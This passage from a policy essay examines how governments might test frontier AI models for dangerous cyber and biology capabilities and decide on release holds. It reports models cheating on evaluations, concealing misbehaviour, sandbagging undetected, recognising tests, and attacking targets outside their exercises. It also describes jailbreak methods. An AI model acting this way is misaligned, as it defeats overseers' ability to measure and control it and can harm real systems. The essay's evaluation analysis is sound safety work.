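| Warning threshold | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the stop threshold | 1.4 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| A quarter | 7.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| An eighth | 14.3 | 7.0 | 3.8 |

A negative number means the developer has a model above the stop threshold before the government has decided what to do. The developer may not have released the model yet, but a thief could steal it. Testing every month instead of every three months would add two months to every figure in the table.

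The doubling times come from research on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The British AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires an 80 percent success rate.

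These figures are rough. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, so the true doubling time is probably a little longer than 89 days. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May the best model it had tested had reached that limit. More importantly, a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Before relying on the formula, a government would need to choose a test of the danger itself, such as breaking into simulated networks, and measure how quickly scores on that test rise.

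The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Hastings-Woodhouse warns that capabilities may improve in jumps. A jump that multiplies a capability by *k*, on top of the usual trend, removes *D* × log₂(*k*) from the time left. If a new training method suddenly doubles Alder's hacking ability, Alder loses 4 months, so the decision comes 1 month too late instead of with 3 months left, as in the first example. With a doubling time of 89 days, a jump of about 22 percent uses up the whole margin.

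A lower warning threshold protects against modest jumps but produces more alerts about harmless models. A large enough jump can still take a model from below the warning threshold to above the stop threshold between two tests. The government then gets both signals at once and can act only in the time left before the developer launches the model.

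## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

Once a warning has reached the government and the developer has handed over the model, testers have to find out what it can do. They would normally start with written questions, which take hours. Practical tasks, simulated attacks and trials with human participants take days or months, but they more closely resemble the real danger. If the model is found to be dangerous, testers also try to defeat its safeguards.

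### Question sets

Testers write a question set on a subject such as virology, give it to both the model and human experts, and compare the scores. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that experts scored 48 percent on its chemistry questions and 38 percent on its biology questions. The best models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry.

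OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a test of 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8 percent.

Refusals can badly distort these scores. On another set, 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63.3 percent, below the expert score of 80 percent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, Astra's score rose to 90 percent. Its real knowledge lies somewhere between those two figures, so the results don't show whether it knows more or less than the experts.

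Once testers have allowed for refusals, a low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much. A high score is weaker evidence that it can, because making a weapon also requires equipment, materials and hands-on skill. Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four question sets on basic laboratory skills because models may have become too good for the scores to distinguish between them.

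### Long practical tasks

In a practical task, the model has to do something rather than describe it. Testers give it a computer, some tools and a goal, such as retrieving hidden text from a protected system. AISI has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calculates a model's time horizon from the results.

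In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a reliable figure, because the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

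| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. An agency worried about hacking has a further problem, because breaking into the marking system is a sign of the ability the agency is looking for.

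METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

Different testers have found cheating in different models. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Its staff review results by hand before publishing them. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI says no cheating has yet got past this review, but warns that reviewers may not keep up with more capable models. The claim that none has got past is hard to verify, because nobody would know about cheating that the reviewers had missed.

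Practical tasks can also become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six of the institute's short hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks couldn't show how much more it could do.

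### Simulated networks

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

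In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

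AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. The result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended network, because the range had no defenders and few of the usual security tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. By May, the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

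Testers can make tests more realistic by using real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

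Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular gave the model different tasks and may have meant different things by "hardened". Still, a government that had only Irregular's results could reasonably have judged Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did.

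### Trials with human participants

The danger from biological weapons depends partly on whether a person can do the laboratory work, which no simulated network can show. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, using the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

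For eight weeks, 77 participants with AI models and 76 without them worked on tasks that represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Neither group had human guidance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure.

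The models may still have helped. Of the people with AI models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

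The trial was also too small for its main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a moderate one.

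Models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Written advice may be a poor way to teach practical skills, and novices may not notice when a model is wrong. They may also have used the models badly; 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, which have different implications for risk because novices can learn to use models better, while practical skill may remain an obstacle for longer.

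Real attackers would face some difficulties the participants didn't, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but they would also have newer models and more than eight weeks. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a government could hardly run one for every release. An occasional trial could still help officials judge how much an exam score means in practice.

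### Attempts to defeat safeguards

Testers try to break a model's safeguards by rewording requests, splitting a task into innocent-looking parts or running software that searches for jailbreaks. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

A good safeguard also has to let harmless requests through. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed only 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent.

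Even a very high refusal rate may not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A safeguard that stops 99.9 percent of attempts would therefore have about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. In practice, attackers improve their chances by learning from their failures, but the developer may notice and close their accounts.

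OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a specialised AI chip. The search tools had access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard rules, which ordinary attackers can't see. OpenAI found new jailbreaks and took measures against them. Four private companies then looked for more and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

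That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that no serious jailbreak remains. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type. According to Raconteur, AISI made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and found that every model was vulnerable. So it is more useful to ask how much time, skill and money a jailbreak takes than whether one exists.

### What ten attempts can show

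Long tests are expensive, so testers often run each one only a few times. AISI gave the leading models ten attempts each at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model reads and writes) per attempt. With so few attempts, luck strongly affects the results.

Suppose that a model fails all ten. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10. This probability falls to 5 percent when

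*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 percent. At that rate, a criminal who ran the model ten times would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

The table shows what the same reasoning implies for other results. For tests with no successes, it gives the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. For the others, it gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

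| Successes | Attempts | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Up to 26 percent |
| 0 | 30 | Up to 10 percent |
| 0 | 100 | Up to 3 percent |
| 0 | 300 | Up to 1 percent |
| 3 | 10 | 7 to 65 percent |
| 6 | 10 | 26 to 88 percent |

The ranges for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If the versions were equally capable, the newer one would by chance have at least six of their nine successes about 18 percent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is further reason to think it was more capable.

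Reducing the upper limit from 26 percent to 3 percent takes ten times as many attempts. Testers can save money by running extra attempts only where the result is still uncertain, and AISI has released a tool that does this. Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct for a simulated network that is easier to attack than a real one, or for testers who use the model badly.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence of safety

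A model can appear safe on a dangerous-capability test for reasons other than a lack of ability. One is poor elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its short hacking tasks so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, where the limit was 40 times higher, models were still improving when they reached it, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens.

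A test result can also go out of date, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since their trial make significantly fewer of the errors that held back their participants. OpenAI describes its evaluations as only a lower bound on what Astra can do.

### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they remark that the situation looks like an evaluation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of its samples from Astra, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

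A model could also deliberately do badly on a test and appear less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms in ordinary tests, but it weakens any conclusion based on a low score.

Recognition also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that before Astra's release, AISI tested what the model would do without being asked. AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not harm anyone. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), it attacked targets outside the exercise, such as open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs, a difference too large to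 be explained by chance in samples of this size.

The results suggest that clear instructions prevent most, but not all, of this behaviour. However, Astra's reasoning often addressed whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified the environment as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of danger to real systems. AISI cautions against being reassured by this because, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real targets.

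METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI noticed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, and told METR about it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers would then need other evidence to tell whether a model that showed no misbehaviour was behaving well or hiding it.

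### Making a passed test more convincing

Stronger elicitation is the most direct remedy. Testers can give the model more tokens, better tools and more attempts, and have specialists adapt the set-up to it. It is hard to know when they have done enough, but one practical rule would be to raise the budget until scores stop improving. By that standard, AISI stopped its tests on The Last Ones too early, although ten attempts at the limit it set could use a billion tokens.

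Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with its restrictions removed, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. Such a version doesn't always score higher. On one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained to comply with all requests scored 0.35. But when a model refuses many questions, as Astra did on the 60 questions about biological threats, testing a version without safeguards can give a single score instead of a wide range of possible scores.

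Testing a model without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking test with some safety filters turned off and with open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Testing centres therefore need strong security, and the most realistic tests may be too dangerous to connect to the internet.

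A safety margin allows for what the testers missed. An agency could use the highest success rate that is plausible given the result, instead of the rate it observed. If Alder 4 failed in all of ten attacks on simulated hospital networks, the agency would assume a success rate of 26 percent. If it failed in all of 100 attacks, the agency would assume 3 percent. This would give Alder a reason to support more thorough testing. The agency could raise the assumed rate further to allow for better tools, based on how much such tools had improved earlier models.

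Margins work only when the uncertainty is fairly small. A margin wide enough to cover METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, would probably flag many models that posed little danger. In such a case, fixing the test would be better than widening the margin.

More time would help with much of this. AISI did not complete all of its planned work on whether developers could monitor Astra reliably, and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A single attempt on a browser can take more than a day, so a test period of a few days leaves little time for repeats. However, longer periods delay useful releases, and the developer may have a newer version ready before the testers finish.

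Testers need more than extra time to find out whether a model has learned to hide its behaviour. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish this, because investigators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

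## Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release

After the tests, the head of the agency must still decide whether the developer may release the model. Suppose that Alder 4 breaks into a simulated hospital network in three of ten attempts. Two careful officials could disagree about whether that makes it too dangerous to release.

### Capability, likely harm and added danger

People often confuse three questions: what a model can do, how likely it is to cause harm with its safeguards in place, and how much its release would add to existing danger. Alder 4 may be very good at hacking but unlikely to cause harm because almost nobody can get past its filters. Or its filters may be poor, but a model with equal hacking ability and equally poor filters may already be on sale, so blocking Alder 4 would protect few hospitals.

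Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one model, as earlier versions did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable blocks most biology research and attempts to write attacks on software, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is less restricted. An agency could reasonably allow the public release of Fable but not Mythos.

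Safeguards reduce harm only where they are switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the lapse lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed it in a report that also downgraded the company's February verdict. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to include someone planning an attack, so the lapse may have done no harm. But an agency that had tested only the public version of the model would have missed it.

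*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) uses the government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 to raise the question of marginal risk, or added danger. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not suspend, had similar capabilities. If so, the suspension removed little danger, because attackers could have switched models. His evidence is thin, however, because the comparison he cites is about coding rather than hacking.

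Testers can measure part of the added danger by comparing a model with tools that anyone can already get. In one test, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra design DNA sequences and compared them with the designs of Ledidi, a free program. OpenAI had decided that winning 90 percent of the comparisons would be worrying, and Astra won about 11 percent. OpenAI has since retired the test because its scores came from another model's predictions instead of laboratory results. A comparison like this also doesn't measure how much a chatbot helps someone who wouldn't know how to use the free program.

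An agency that judges each model only by the risk it adds can approve many small increases that add up to a large one. Suppose the limit for a single release is an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a major attack, and each new model adds 0.3. Every model passes, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 3 points. The agency should therefore also track the total increase since a fixed date. If the total gets too high, blocking the next model won't bring it down, but the agency can demand stronger safeguards from every developer.

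### Capability thresholds

The simplest rule is a capability threshold, a level of ability above which a developer must add safeguards or may not release the model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider capability a better guide to risk than training compute, and easier to measure than risk itself.

Someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it wasn't clear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, and OpenAI's biology tests for Astra suggest that it still isn't. In one test, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called it preliminary. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. Both scores are low enough that a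 modest change in the threshold wouldn't have mattered, but a score of 0.7 would be much harder to judge.

A capability threshold also does not account for a model's safeguards or how much danger the model would add. That is acceptable if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to do more to protect the model. An outright ban at the threshold is harder to defend, because it would block a well-guarded model along with an unguarded one.

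### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A threshold for AI might limit how much a model increases the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

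A limit on how much risk a model may pose addresses what people care about. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a finished product to sell, that the product's risk is acceptable. But risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. An agency would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and then work out how capable the model can be before the risk exceeds that level.

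For example, suppose the agency will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that someone uses Alder 4 to cause a fatal attack on a hospital. It estimates that 200 people a year would try, that each has a 1 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and that 5 percent of successful break-ins would kill someone. If *s* is the model's success rate at breaking in, the yearly risk is about

200 × 0.01 × *s* × 0.05 = 0.1 × *s*

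This stays below 0.001 only if *s* is below 1 percent. To support that claim, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. Better safeguards would allow a higher success rate. If only 0.2 percent of attackers got past them, Alder 4 could succeed 5 percent of the time and still meet the limit.

The example also shows how much the method depends on a guess. Nobody knows whether 200 people would try, and if the true number were 2,000, the capability threshold would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The calculation is still useful because it makes the guess explicit. An official who declared a 1 percent success rate acceptable without doing the calculation would be making the same guess without stating it.

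### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, argues through a series of claims, including:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide.
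- Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects the models' behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

A safety case can take account of safeguards and behaviour as well as capability, and it can fit a model that no existing test suits. But if it depends on several uncertain claims, it can be less likely to hold than any one of them. If five independent claims are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. Anthropic's argument is less fragile because some of its claims back up others, but those claims can still fail together. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would undermine several claims at once.

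The developer also chooses what goes into the argument. Anthropic's report includes a review of the risk assessment written by its own model, Claude. This review may catch errors, but it is hardly independent. A government that relied on safety cases would need reviewers skilled enough to find what a developer had left out.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of rule affects who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, which will often be the case.

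| Rule | What someone must show | Who normally bears the burden | Result if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can do a specific dangerous thing | The agency or its testers | Release |
| Risk threshold | The estimated risk is above or below a limit | Whichever side the law requires to produce the estimate | Depends on the law |
| Safety case | The model is safe enough for the planned release | The developer | Hold |

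A developer can reverse the burden of proof under a capability threshold by acting before it has proof that a model has reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company therefore tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard. A law could also impose restrictions when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Developers with poor tests would then face more restrictions than those with good tests, which would encourage better testing.

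Sexton goes further and wants a mandatory review, before any launch, of whether the model is safe to release. Putting the whole burden of proof on developers has drawbacks, though, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is harmless, and large companies can afford to write long safety cases more easily than small ones can.

A sensible compromise is to divide the burden of proof. The agency would have to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, or that the developer's tests are too poor to tell whether it has. The developer would then have to make a safety case for its safeguards. Most models would never reach that stage, and the safeguards would be explained by the developer, which designed them and understands them best.

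### How much an alarm is worth

Whatever the rule, the agency will make mistakes. Suppose that it reviews 40 models, of which 5 percent, or 2 models, are truly dangerous. Its test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. On average, it will flag

- 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models, and
- 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 safe ones.

Of the 5.4 flagged models, 1.6 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. The test clears 34.6 models, of which 0.4 are dangerous, so a cleared model has about a 1 percent chance.

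Most of the alarms are false, even though the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, because there are 19 times as many safe models as dangerous ones. If *b* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *f* the share of safe models that it flags, then

chance that a flagged model is dangerous = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

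The table keeps the same test but changes how common dangerous models are.

| Dangerous models among those reviewed | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 percent | 67 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 89 percent | 18 percent |

If dangerous models become more common as AI improves, a larger share of a test's alarms will be correct, but a larger share of the models it clears will be dangerous. An agency that kept using the same test in the same way would gradually release dangerous models more often.

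If a flagged model fails a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 30 to 77 percent. If it passes, the chance falls to about 9 percent. But real tests are rarely independent. Two hacking tests may both underestimate a model for the same reason, such as allowing it too few tokens, so the agency usually learns less from the second result than these figures suggest.

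### When a hold is worth its cost

A 30 percent chance of danger may or may not justify a hold. That depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous
- *L*, the loss that its release would add if it is
- *a*, the share of that loss that a hold would avert
- *C*, the cost of the hold, including lost sales and delayed benefits

If the agency allows the release, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it orders a hold, the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *a*), but society pays *C*. The hold is therefore worthwhile when

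*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*L* × *a*)

Suppose that a hold on Alder 4 would cost $0.5 billion and that a dangerous release would cause $50 billion in damage. If the hold would avert 40 percent of the damage, it is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2.5 percent (0.5 / (50 × 0.4)). If it would avert only 2 percent, the probability has to be above 50 percent.

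| Share of the loss that a hold averts | Hold if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 percent or less | Never |

A model flagged by the test in the previous example has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and holding it would cost $0.5 billion. If a hold averts 40 percent of the loss, it would save an expected $5.9 billion, so the agency should hold the model even though most flagged models are safe. If a hold averts only 2 percent, the expected saving falls to about $0.3 billion, which is less than the cost, and the agency should let the model go ahead despite the test result.

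This makes *a* as important as anything the testers measure. Its value depends on how soon someone else releases an equally capable model and on what defenders accomplish in the meantime. A government that orders a hold but doesn't use the time may be paying $0.5 billion for a short delay. People arguing about release spend much more effort on whether a model is dangerous than on whether a hold would help.

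The agency must avoid counting the availability of equivalent models twice. If they are already public, *L* is small because the release adds little. If they will appear in three months, *L* may be large but *a* is small.

### Where the calculation falls short

The rule treats the decision as final, but an agency can end a hold. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Waiting also lets the agency learn more. Suppose Alder 4 has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, just below the 2.5 percent needed for a full hold. A two-week delay would cost $20 million, but if it allowed a conclusive test, finding a dangerous model and then holding it would save an expected $390 million. No real test is conclusive, but a much less reliable one would still justify the delay.

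Very large losses cause a different problem. If the possible loss is $5 trillion instead of $50 billion, the rule favours a 40-percent-effective hold whenever the probability of danger is above 0.025 percent, but nobody can tell a probability of 0.02 percent from one of 0.03 percent. Opponents of release-blocking powers can fairly object that an official could justify blocking almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Supporters can reply that some of these disasters could happen, and that it would be reckless to ignore them because they are hard to estimate. Requiring the agency to describe a specific path from the model to the harm, as in the hospital example, would at least rule out the vaguest fears.

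Even for ordinary losses, the probabilities may be little more than opinions. If one expert thinks Alder 4 has a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous and another says 20 percent, the rule favours release on the first estimate and a hold on the second. Averaging them gives about 10 percent and favours a hold, but only because the average treats the two experts as equally credible. In such cases, the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof.

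The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of whom they fall on. The developer and its customers bear most of the cost of a hold, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Suppose the developer would bear the full $0.5 billion cost of the hold but only 1 percent of the damage from an attack, through lawsuits and lost business. If the hold would avert 40 percent of the loss, a company that cared only about its own money would release the model even if it were certain the model was dangerous. Companies have held models back anyway, so they evidently have other motives, but a government can't count on those.

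Officials have skewed incentives too. The public will blame an agency for an attack by a model it approved, but few people will notice the medical discovery or software fix that a needless hold delayed. An agency may also be tempted to favour companies with friends in government, which is one of Sexton's main concerns about the current American arrangements.

Other industries sometimes set stricter risk limits to protect particular groups. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet such limits for places like schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI agency could similarly set a stricter limit for attacks on hospitals than on online shops. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set these limits, because how much risk a society should accept is not a technical question.

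### Skills that help both attackers and defenders

Dual-use capabilities make it hard to estimate the harm of withholding a model, because blocking one that finds software flaws hinders the engineers who fix them as well as the criminals who exploit them.

The benefits are substantial. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

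Anderljung and colleagues thought that automatically finding flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can find and exploit them. Repairing flaws is probably harder than finding them, and an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. If maintainers could fix 20 flaws a week, they would need more than six months to fix the 588 new Linux flaws alone, and users would still have to install the updates.

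The cost of holding a model includes the defensive benefits lost during the hold. Suppose that releasing Alder 4 would let defenders prevent $1 billion in damage during that time. The cost of holding it rises from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. If the hold averts 40 percent of the loss, the probability of danger needed to justify it rises from 2.5 percent to 7.5 percent. But if trusted partners get the model during the hold and achieve 80 percent of the defensive benefit, the cost falls to $0.7 billion and the required probability to 3.5 percent. Giving defenders early access therefore makes it easier to justify keeping a model from everyone else.

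Biology is harder to filter because a researcher studying how a virus evades the immune system may ask the same things as someone trying to build a weapon, and broad filters stop both. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Anthropic recorded about 40 percent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. The company says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, most of the blocks it removed had been stopping harmless work.

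One solution is to base access on who the user is. Developers run programmes that give verified security firms and life scientists fuller access, but credentials are an imperfect guide to intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Checking who users are makes misuse harder, but developers still need to monitor what users do.

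### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

So far, developers have made most of the decisions to release or withhold dangerous models, using thresholds they wrote themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

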